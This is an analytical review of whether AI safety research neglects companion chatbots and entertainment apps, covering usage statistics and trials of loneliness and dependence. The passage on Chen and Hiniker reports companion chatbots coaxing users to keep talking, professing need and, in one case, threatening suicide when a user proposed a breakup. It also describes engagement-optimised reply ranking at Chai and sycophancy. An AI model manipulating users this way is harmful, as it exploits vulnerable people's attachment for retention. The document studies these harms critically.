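# Does AI Safety Research Neglect Companion Chatbots and Entertainment Apps?

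## What the question means and how it could be answered

A companion app is a product sold as a simulated friend, partner or character to talk with. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users name a companion, design its avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a lover. On Character.AI, users create characters for one another to chat with. AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and since at least 2023 critics have complained that it pays too little attention to these products. Some suspect that researchers neglect them because a paper on chatbot girlfriends doesn't impress colleagues the way a paper on rogue superintelligence does.

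Companion apps overlap with two other kinds of product, entertainment apps and general assistants. Entertainment apps are sold mainly for fun, for example a story game in which the model narrates and the player steers. Much of their use is role-play, in which the model, the user or both play a character. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chatbots for many tasks, and some people also use them for company. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing aid. Everyone in the survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so the study doesn't show how common this crossover is among casual users. Even so, a count of only companion-app customers would miss some of the people who use chatbots for company. In 2025 the FTC,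 the US consumer-protection regulator, looked beyond companion-app makers when it sent out questions about companion products. They went to the maker of Character.AI and six other companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, whose best-known chatbots are general assistants.

### How a companion app works

A companion chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage plausibly. A company can use one model for many characters. Chai's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who supply models to the Chai chat app, describes a single model as the "engine" for conversations with some five million user-made characters.

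The app gives the language model a particular character through a persona, a piece of text it places in the model's instructions before the user types anything. On Chai, the persona consists of a name, a description of the character's personality and an example conversation for the model to imitate. Researchers who build characters for testing write similar personas. The character cards in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation of AI companions, specify an identity, a relationship role and a speaking style. The relationship has to explain why the user would confide in the character and keep coming back.

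A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the app also stores past chats, or notes on them, and gives the model the relevant parts when the user returns. Someone who mentioned a job interview on Monday can get a question about it on Thursday. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) treats whether, when and how to use this history as a separate design choice, because the people in the study welcomed continuity but also described old matters resurfacing when they did not want them to.

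*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) combines these parts to explain why people get attached. It draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. Replies that fit what the user has just written give the relationship a present, memory gives it a past, and a steady personality makes the chatbot seem like someone. None of this requires the system to feel anything, and the posters often knew it was artificial but still felt guilt or grief. The account also explains why a forgotten detail or a model update can feel to a user like trouble in a relationship, while the same fault in a spreadsheet would only be a nuisance.

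The last component is whatever brings people back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one method used at Chai. The chatbot model drafts several candidate replies, a second model trained on earlier users' behaviour scores them for how engaging they are likely to be, and the app discards those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying model was tiny by today's standards, so the exact figures matter less than what the method was designed to increase. Conversation length and retention both measure how much people use the app, not whether they are better off for using it.

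Chatbots can also hook users through the conversation itself. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. In the interviews and extracts, chatbots coaxed users to keep talking and professed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker trace such patterns to companies' interest in keeping customers. That is plausible, but chat logs cannot show whether a company designed a given behaviour or the model learned it from melodrama in its training text. The companies' internal documents could show this, and the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demands them. It also tells each company to list the features that make chats longer or more frequent.

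### Which researchers, and how much attention

Whether AI safety research neglects companion chatbots and entertainment apps depends heavily on who counts as part of the field. Narrow safety research is work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable models to prevent misalignment (pursuit of goals that their makers did not intend), misuse and catastrophe. Broad harm research is all research on harm from AI, including work in human-computer interaction, psychology, ethics and public health.

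Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences using a definition very close to the narrow one. They chose it because it matches the frameworks in which leading AI companies set out the risks they will act on, and they call their definitions their main design decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want the field to adopt a definition much closer to the broad one, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but would still treat bias and privacy as outside their field. They think the definition matters because a field's boundary affects which researchers policymakers consult and which projects get priority.

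The narrow definition of AI safety risks making the charge of neglect true by definition, because it excludes work unrelated to catastrophe, such as a study of lonely teenagers and their chatbots. Silva and Oduro faced the same problem when they studied the treatment of racial harm. Besides sorting papers into fields, they checked whether each abstract mentioned any harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. About 11% of safety papers did, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A fair test for companion apps would likewise search papers that meet the narrow definition for any sign of the subject, such as an experiment on emotional manipulation or on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

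The broad definition brings the opposite risk, that a count covers too few venues. None of the ten conferences is devoted to human-computer interaction. Manoli and colleagues presented their study at CHI, the leading conference in that field, so a search limited to machine learning and AI ethics venues would miss it. Safety research in the narrow sense could neglect companion apps even if broader research on harm does not.

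It matters which group does the work, because results do not pass easily between these groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were within one field or the other. A psychologist's finding about attachment may take a long time to reach the people who train the models.

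Some further terms make the charge measurable. Exposure is how many people use a system in a given way, and how often and for how long. The FTC's order shows what good data would look like: daily and monthly users, sessions per day and minutes per session, with the median user reported separately from the heaviest 5%. The separation matters because two apps with equal audiences can differ enormously if one has a core of people who talk to it for six hours a day. Attention is the research effort that a use receives, whether in papers, citations, tests, staff or money. Dividing one share by the other gives an attention ratio:

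attention ratio = share of research ÷ share of exposure (or of harm)

If companionship took up 10% of the time people spend with chatbots and 2% of the research on them (both numbers are invented), the ratio of its research share to its usage share would be 0.2. A ratio below 1 means that a use gets a smaller share of the research than of people's time.

Finally, status is the esteem that a topic brings to the people who study or build it. A topic can be important and still have low status, as sewage engineering does. Status is not part of measuring a gap in research, but it is one possible explanation once someone has shown that the gap exists.

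### Four claims inside the word "neglect"

People who say that safety research neglects companion apps may mean any of the following.

1. Few papers on them exist (the count claim).
2. Few exist relative to how much people use them (the use claim).
3. Few exist relative to the harm they do (the harm claim).
4. Fewer exist than would do the most good (the priority claim).

A literature search could refute the count claim once someone defines "few". In 2026, Chen and Hiniker still described research on companion design as a "small but growing body of work". But *Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes a tutorial on the subject at a 2025 AI safety workshop run by a Berkeley research centre. (Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for emotional support so much that it displaces other people or activities.) Thirteen researchers took part.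 That is hardly a research programme, but it refutes the extreme claim that nobody in AI safety had noticed the subject.

The use claim fails if the attention ratio for exposure is 1 or above. The answer may depend on whether exposure is counted in users or hours, since a use with few but devoted users looks small by the first measure and large by the second. A low ratio is not necessarily a fault. Spelling correction reaches an enormous number of people but deserves very little safety research, because so little can go wrong.

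For that reason the harm claim is the more serious accusation. Good studies finding that the harm is slight would refute it, as would evidence that research already keeps pace with the harm. But a use that nobody studies will have few documented injuries, and people may then take the thin record as a reason to study something else. Evidence that accumulates without researchers, such as lawsuits and complaints to regulators, helps correct for this, although it favours dramatic cases over common ones.

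The priority claim is that the next researcher or grant would do more good studying companion apps than elsewhere. It could be false because some other danger is far larger, as people who put catastrophic risk first believe. It could also be false because companies would ignore the findings, in which case even a serious harm would not justify much more study. Counting papers cannot settle this, because more research on companion apps could be a waste even if existing research lags far behind their use, and a subject with thousands of papers could deserve thousands more. A critic who establishes the count claim still has to make most of the case for funders to move their money.

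### Early versions of the charge

Leventov (2023) made the complaint to the effective altruism movement in *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated*. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has had a large influence on AI safety. The post appeared in July 2023 on the movement's forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Leventov observed that people discussing the immediate dangers of AI named bias, misinformation and election manipulation, but hardly ever AI romance. The two communities seemed even less worried than the press. They rarely raised the subject, and a post called *In defense of chatbot romance* had been popular with readers.

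Leventov gave about 75% confidence to the prediction that AI partners, if left unregulated, would harm society on the scale of unregulated social media. Leventov argued that young men who settle for an artificial girlfriend after a few rejections would later find real dating dull and frustrating, so fewer couples would form and fewer children would be born. Leventov claimed no expertise in psychology and invited experts to rebut the argument. The post's only evidence of neglect is an impression of two websites. It does not count existing research, and the harm it predicts had not yet happened when it was written.

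The most telling reply came from a commenter who accepted much of this but denied that it mattered enough. The commenter wrote that social media is scarcely a problem next to the other causes that effective altruists work on. Even if the disputed findings about teenage depression hold up, the commenter argued, it ranks far below neglected diseases, and further still below the possible mistreatment of digital minds. The commenter was disputing the priority claim, not the count and use claims. Leventov answered that, by this standard, most of the movement's causes would be negligible next to the worst imaginable futures, and that social media damages society's ability to reach decisions about AI, which the other causes depend on. So the two disagreed less about chatbots than about how bad social media has been, and whether harm to public reasoning is one problem among many or makes all the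 others worse.

A year later, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab made the same charge in *MIT Technology Review*. Their essay, *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* (Mahari and Pataranutaporn, 2024), opened with the sentence "AI concerns overemphasize harms arising from subversion rather than seduction." They used "subversion" for systems that escape human control and "seduction" for systems that people do not want to leave. They conceded that novels and television also provoked alarms about addiction, but people had to produce every page and episode. A generative model can produce endless material to suit one person, and a sycophantic one mirrors whatever affection the user shows it. They feared that people who get enough practice at taking without giving may lose the ability to deal with others who have wishes of their own.

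Like Leventov's post, the essay is a forecast with a call for research, but its target differs somewhat from that of later critics. Mahari and Pataranutaporn reproach lawmakers for lack of interest and discuss safety researchers mainly as possible helpers. They suggest that alignment training, which adjusts a model to human preferences, could also make it less addictive, and that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could find the parts responsible. If they are right, narrow safety research could address companion apps with its existing tools, and lack of expertise would be a weaker excuse for neglecting them.

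*Relational harm*, a LessWrong post by a therapist, makes a related complaint: safety discussions focus more on false or biased information than on what an emotionally responsive system does to the person talking to it. These objections share a general form that is older than companion apps. Roytburg and Miller call it the distraction argument, which holds that concern for unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening. Whether it holds for companion apps is mostly an empirical question. Answering it requires measuring how much people use the apps, then the harms and benefits that result, and then comparing the amount of research with both. If there is a gap, prestige can be weighed against other explanations, such as the difficulty of getting data from companies. Deciding where money and people should go comes last, because it depends on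 all the earlier answers and on a judgement about what else the same effort could achieve.

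## How many people use AI for company and entertainment

Researchers can measure how much people use AI for company or entertainment by counting users, messages, hours or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), and the choice of unit can greatly change the result. If a student sends ChatGPT a hundred messages in a month and three are about a break-up, the student counts as one person who confides in chatbots, but only 3% of the messages count as confiding. Token counts give more weight to long chats, because an app usually sends the model the earlier conversation again with each new message, so the same text is counted many times. Hours probably come closest to measuring what worries people about companion apps, but companies rarely publish them.

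### Visits to dedicated platforms

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) provides data for rough estimates of the hours people spend on companion websites. ("Parasocial" describes a one-sided relationship, such as a fan's with a film star.) The paper covers 110 products, seven of them general assistants, and uses traffic figures for January to March 2025 from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company. The hours in the last column come from multiplying the paper's worldwide averages for two kinds of platform.

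| Platforms | Visitors a month | Visits per visitor | Minutes per visit | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use (for example friendship and romance together) | 13 million | 16 | 6 | about 21 million |
| Romantic and sexual only | 29 million | 3 | 5 | about 7 million |

The romantic and sexual sites have more than twice as many visitors as the mixed-use platforms, which include Character.AI, but people spend nearly three times as many hours on the mixed-use platforms. The number of visitors matters more for concerns about children stumbling on sexual material, while the hours matter more for concerns about dependence.

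These hours could be quite inaccurate. The minutes are unweighted averages across products, so an obscure site counts as much as a very popular one. Qian and colleagues used a free trial account that covered websites much better than mobile apps. They also counted Snapchat as a mixed-use platform because it has a built-in chatbot. To adjust for people who ignore the chatbot, they multiplied Snapchat's traffic by about 18%, the share of Snapchat users who engage with the chatbot. The adjusted figure still includes those users' visits to message their friends.

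The largest gap in the scan is China. About 10% of the companies included had their headquarters there, but Qian and colleagues searched in English and concentrated on English-language products, and they acknowledge that a larger market may exist in other languages. Their scan therefore cannot give a world total. It is more informative about Britain, where romantic and sexual sites drew 44% of visits to companion platforms, compared with 30% worldwide.

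People aged 18 to 24 made up nearly 39% of users of mixed-use and romantic platforms, but Qian and colleagues suspect that many of them were minors who had lied about their age. Totals from the companies are even harder to interpret than these age figures. Manoli and colleagues cite a figure of more than 30 million Replika users by August 2024, up from 2 million in early 2018, but this does not show how many people still open the app or how long they spend on it.

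### What the logs of ChatGPT and Claude count

Many people who talk to a chatbot for company never visit a companion site, so the logs of general assistants matter too. The largest study of these logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI economists and outside academics. The researchers used a language model to sort messages by topic. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the sample was 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, dated May 2024 to June 2025.

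Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. *ChatGPT's most searched* (De Vynck, *Washington Post*, 2025) reports that the role-play label covered users treating ChatGPT as an "AI girlfriend". It gives the figures as shares of conversations, but the classifier labelled single messages, using up to ten earlier ones as context. If intimate conversations run longer than others, they make up a smaller share of conversations than of messages.

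The classifier could give each message only one of 24 topic labels, but people can talk about almost any topic for company. A copy of the classifier's instructions, which cipherself posted as *openai classifier prompts*, has separate labels for relationships, role-play, small talk, recipes and specific information. If someone gave ChatGPT a name and talked to it every evening about dinner and football, most of their messages would be labeled as recipes, specific information or small talk, and few would be counted in the 1.9% or the 0.4%.

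The same study also sorted ChatGPT messages by intent, which gives a much higher figure. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 11% of messages as "expressing". These messages neither ask for information nor request a task, and they usually involve reflection, exploration or play. Some are surely idle chat, so 11% overstates companionship, but it is almost five times the share under the two topic labels combined.

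*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead labeled turns by the role the user gave the chatbot. In a collection of chats donated by users, ChatGPT was an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. The companion role became more common over time, and voice conversations seemed to encourage it. People who donate their chat histories may be unusual. Turns and messages are nearly the same unit, so the gap between 2% and 14% must come mostly from the sample and the labels.

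*What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, cites the 1.9% and 0.4% as evidence that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend". That may well be true, but shares of messages can't establish it, because they could be this low even if a great many people confided in ChatGPT now and then.

OpenAI has published newer data through a project called Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated in October, runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and these omissions make personal uses look like a larger share of the whole. In its February report on the project, OpenAI (2026) said that it also excludes users who declare an age under 18 and people who have opted out of having their chats used for training. The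 first exclusion removes teenagers, the group that parents and regulators worry about most. People who confide in a chatbot may also be more likely than others to opt out, though nobody outside the company can check.

A growing share of personal use is poor evidence of growing companionship, because "personal" covers nearly everything people do outside their jobs. The work share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations in four countries and counted coursework separately. Even so, personal use made up about 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, and more than 60% in India and Brazil. Health was a leading subject in all four countries. Self-reflection was also prominent in Brazil, creative writing in Nigeria, and translation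 and religious questions in Pakistan.

The main source on Claude is *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, a study by Anthropic (2025) of its own logs. It covered about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts between 6 and 19 April 2025. Of these, 2.9% were "affective", meaning that people wanted things such as personal advice, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. Company and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations in the sample. Anthropic counted whole conversations, so its 2.9% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.9%, and two weeks of data cannot show a trend.

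Qian and colleagues combined Anthropic's figures with an experiment on ChatGPT and estimated that between 3.4% and 39.8% of the use of general assistants is companion-like. Neither figure is reliable. They got 3.4% by adding 0.5% for company and role-play to Anthropic's affective total of 2.9%, which already included both. They meant the upper figure to combine emotional support (17.3%), small talk (39.8%) and role-play (about 7%), which add up to about 64%, but 39.8% is the share for small talk alone. The experiment's participants had also been told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month, unlike ordinary users.

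The same assumptions affect their comparison of visit lengths. They report that people spend between 46 seconds and 1 minute 47 seconds per visit on companion-like use of assistants, much less than the six minutes on mixed-use platforms. But the two ends of that range are in the same ratio as 17.3% and 39.8%, the assumed shares of companion use, so it looks as though they multiplied the length of an ordinary visit by each share. If so, nobody measured how long people spend when they turn to ChatGPT for company, and it could easily be more than six minutes.

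### Which chats count as role-play

Role-play is the hardest use to classify, because the same chat can be a game, a piece of fiction and a form of company. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, which has more than 20 million active users. They analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and 2,468 character descriptions, some from the most popular characters and some chosen at random. They found that users mainly wanted intimate role-play with a plot, often with a character who holds power over them, and open-ended stories in fantasy settings. They argue that this contradicts the common picture of people looking for companionship.

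They acknowledge that the descriptions show what creators wanted a character to do, not what happened in the chats. A person could start a mafia romance for the plot and keep returning because the character is kind to them. The finding is a good reason not to assume that every Character.AI user is seeking a friend, but it cannot show how many users found one anyway.

The way Anthropic separated role-play from fiction probably lowered its figure. Before counting affective conversations, it removed those about creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogue, because it considered them uses of Claude as a tool. That makes sense for a novelist who wants a scene between two spies, but less so for someone who asks Claude to write a boyfriend's half of a dialogue and supplies the other half. People also present sexual role-play as fiction because a model is less likely to refuse it that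 way. Anthropic's filter could have removed both kinds of chat.

Anthropic checked its screening and found that human raters and Claude agreed on 93.9% of decisions about content creation, according to the study's appendix. That is good agreement, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because people and models can apply the same questionable definition consistently. The roughly 6% disagreement is also large compared with the whole affective category, which was 2.9% of conversations, though the errors may have had nothing to do with role-play. Anthropic could settle the matter by counting the excluded chats in which the user speaks as a character and publishing that number separately.

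The highest figures for role-play come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and programming made up 15% to 20%.

The 52% is role-play's share of the tokens handled by open-weight models on OpenRouter, not of all AI use or all OpenRouter traffic. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so their role-play amounted to roughly a sixth of the total. Closed models such as Claude and GPT accounted for 42% of role-play traffic in the most recent weeks. Including them brings role-play to about 30% of all tokens on the platform, though this is approximate because the figures cover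 slightly different periods. Programming's share had meanwhile passed 50%.

OpenRouter defined role-play much more broadly than Anthropic did, including role-playing games, adult content and some creative dialogue. Nearly 60% of the tokens in this category were labeled as games, 15.4% as adult content and 15.6% as writers' resources, so some of this "role-play" may be help with novels. The labels came from about 0.25% of prompts, sent by customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in a companion app could be mostly the description of the persona, with very little of what the user typed.

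OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They include many developers and hobbyists, who often choose open-weight models because those have fewer content filters. A promotion could also change what people use the models for. Use of xAI's models was mostly programming until late November 2025, when role-play and other uses rose. Aubakirova and colleagues connect this to free access through consumer apps. Their study shows that role-play is a major use of open-weight models, which matters because nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. But it can't show how common role-play is among the public.

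Researchers could avoid much of this dispute by reporting results under several definitions. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, McBain and colleagues (2026) did this for mental health. They separated conversations about a crisis, conversations framed in clinical terms and emotional use in general, and called for standard reporting. Role-play could have similar levels, from fiction the user requests, to stories in which the user plays a part, to an ongoing relationship with one character.

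### Surveys, and a ranking drawn from Reddit

Surveys count people, and they include teenagers, whom OpenAI leaves out. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed US teenagers in April and May 2025. According to Kieserman and colleagues, 72% had interacted with an "AI companion". *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of the participants, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

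Age and country may explain part of the gap between 72% and 33%, but the wording of the question also matters. "Have you used an AI companion?" is about a type of product, so a teenager who plays fantasy adventures on Character.AI can say yes without ever having wanted company. The same teenager may say no to "Have you used AI as a companion?", which is about a purpose, while someone who confides in ChatGPT but has never opened a companion app may say yes. Gallup's results show how much the purpose matters, since twice as many of the same young people had asked AI for advice as had used it as a companion. That advice could be emotional or practical.

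The headline figure of 72% counts a teenager who tried a chatbot once the same as one who talks to it every night. To estimate exposure, researchers have to ask how many days and minutes people spent with chatbots over a fixed period, such as the past week. Naming the products would also help, because people disagree about what a companion is. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, while around 10% of Replika users used it for practical purposes.

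A widely shared ranking of the uses of generative AI may mislead because of its sample. Zao-Sanders based it mainly on what people had written about those uses on Reddit. Therapy and companionship came second in 2024 and first in 2025, according to *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on neglected AI risks. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, objected that the ranking came without a methodology and that Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male.

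Even a perfect sample of Reddit posts would not show how common each use is, because people post about what they find interesting. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot is more likely to post about it than someone who asks it to shorten an email. The ranking therefore measures how much Reddit users talk about each use. It can show that people use chatbots for therapy and companionship and what those uses mean to them, but not that they are the most common uses. Chalkidis and Søgaard consider the ranking alongside the ChatGPT study and conclude that personal guidance is a growing use, with therapy and companionship as notable cases. The ChatGPT logs support the claim that personal guidance is growing better than the ranking supports the claim that therapy and companionship are notable cases.

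### From a share of messages to people and hours

A small share of an enormous service can still be large. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent around 2.5 billion messages a day. That is 17.5 billion a week, or 25 per user. Adding OpenAI's two topic labels, 1.9% and 0.4%, gives:

17.5 billion × 2.3% ≈ 400 million messages a week

The number of people who sent these messages depends on how many each person sent. If each sent 100 a week, only 4 million people sent them, or 0.6% of users. If each sent three a week, about 134 million people did, or 19% of users. The second figure is close to the fifth of ChatGPT users that Manoli and colleagues cite, so a high estimate of people and a low estimate of messages can both be right. OpenAI could replace these guesses with real figures by publishing how many accounts send at least one such message a week and how many send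 more than 100.

Comparing ChatGPT with dedicated platforms requires a guess about how long each message takes. If writing a message and reading the reply takes one minute, 400 million messages a week come to about 29 million hours a month. At half a minute, they come to about 15 million. People spent about 21 million hours a month on the mixed-use companion sites in Qian and colleagues' scan, which the ChatGPT total would match at about 43 seconds per message. The time spent on this 2.3% of ChatGPT use is therefore probably of the same order as all the time spent on those sites.

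Similar total hours can come from very different amounts of use per person. The average visitor to a mixed-use platform spends 96 minutes a month there. If 134 million people share ChatGPT's 29 million hours, each spends an average of 13 minutes. Dependence seems more likely in the smaller group of heavier users, but a minor fault in how ChatGPT answers distressed people would reach ten times as many people. The comparison leaves out most companion use on phones, which would raise the dedicated platforms' total.

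OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. If they are weekly users with the same habits as in 2025, they send about 575 million such messages a week, a little over 40% more than the 2025 estimate. Counting "expressing" messages instead of those under the two topic labels would make the estimate almost five times as large.

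## What harms and benefits have been measured

The number of people using chatbots matters only if chatbots affect them, and those effects are harder to establish than the number of users. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so loneliness and heavy use could be correlated even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Randomised trials address this problem by assigning people to treatments by chance. Longitudinal studies question the same people more than once, so they can at least show which came first, which a one-off survey can't do. Audits examine products without measuring their effects on users, and case reports can show that a harm occurs but not how often.

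A claim of harm also needs a comparison. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count people as harmed if a companion leaves them worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. An app that nags people to come back might be better for a lonely person than no app, but worse than the same app without the nagging. Some trials compare a chatbot with no chatbot and others compare two versions of a chatbot, so their results can appear to conflict when they don't.

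### Short-term relief from loneliness

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from experiments on short conversations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a scale up to 100.

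| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, after a chat with the chatbot. Talking to another participant helped about as much, but that participant was a stranger doing a paid online task, so the result doesn't show that chatbots help as much as friends do. It is less certain that the chatbot helped more than YouTube. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after the chatbot and not after YouTube, but that alone does not establish a difference between the two, and the groups were small. The analysis left out 374 of the 601 recruits. Of these, 305 had failed a comprehension check,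 mostly by misreading a confusing question, and ignoring that question did not change the findings. Most of the others had realized that the chatbot posing as a human was a chatbot.

In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that daily conversations with a companion chatbot kept reducing loneliness over a week. Another experiment suggested that feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competently the chatbot managed the conversation. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers limiting their claim to relief "at least at the time scales of a day and a week". That limit is sensible because short-term relief may not last.

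Research on older people has found similar results. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, includes ten studies that measured loneliness before and after people used a conversational agent. The improvements ranged from almost nothing to large, and loneliness did not worsen in any study. But these figures come only from people who received the agent, so they would include any improvement among people who joined a study at a low point and would have recovered anyway.

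Users often say that companion apps help them. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 reviews of Replika and found that 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness gave an average of 4.7 stars, while the others gave 4.0. As the researchers acknowledge, reviewers are self-selected, and lonely people may simply give higher ratings. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop that Anthropic co-organised, lists further benefits, including a safe place to explore one's identity, practice at social skills and support for people who have no other source of it. These benefits are plausible, but much of the evidence for them is still self-reported.

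Trials almost entirely neglect the benefit of fun. A loneliness scale doesn't record what someone gains from an enjoyable hour in a fantasy adventure. If researchers measure only distress, the best result an entertainment app can get is no harm, and any comparison of harms with benefits will be biased against it.

Evidence about chatbots built for therapy can't fill these gaps. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, treats short-term symptom relief from structured therapeutic chatbots as the stronger finding, but limits it to those chatbots. A program that guides users through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises is a different product from a simulated girlfriend, even if both run on the same model.

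### Trials that lasted for weeks

In the best-known long trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation. Some could talk about anything, some got a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), and some got a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The personal prompts were meant to resemble talking to a companion app.

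The trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The first three rows below compare the conditions people were assigned to, and the last shows how these measures correlated with how long people chose to talk. A dash means the researchers did not report a significant difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
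|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts against free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not assigned) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between assigned conditions are tiny. The loneliness scale ran from 1 to 4, and participants began at an average of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.04. People who used the engaging voice ended up less dependent than people who typed, and personal prompts left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. These results don't fit the simple worry that more humanlike chatbots are more addictive.

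Even these estimates don't isolate the effect of the assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent using the chatbot. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so the assignment itself changed that time. If a voice makes people talk longer and talking longer makes them dependent, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's harm. When the researchers let the effect of each mode vary with time, the advantages of voice shrank among heavier users, and heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than heavy use of text.

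The trial didn't assign participants to talk for longer, so the last row, which looks the most alarming, doesn't establish that longer use made people lonelier. The analysis allows for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the result. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

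The trial also did not include very heavy use. Its heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day, slightly more than three hours a week, a level that everyone in Manoli and colleagues' survey exceeded. Most trial participants (71.5%) had never used a companion app.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, that varied the chatbot's warmth directly. The researchers made five versions of an open-weight model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized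 whether people discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

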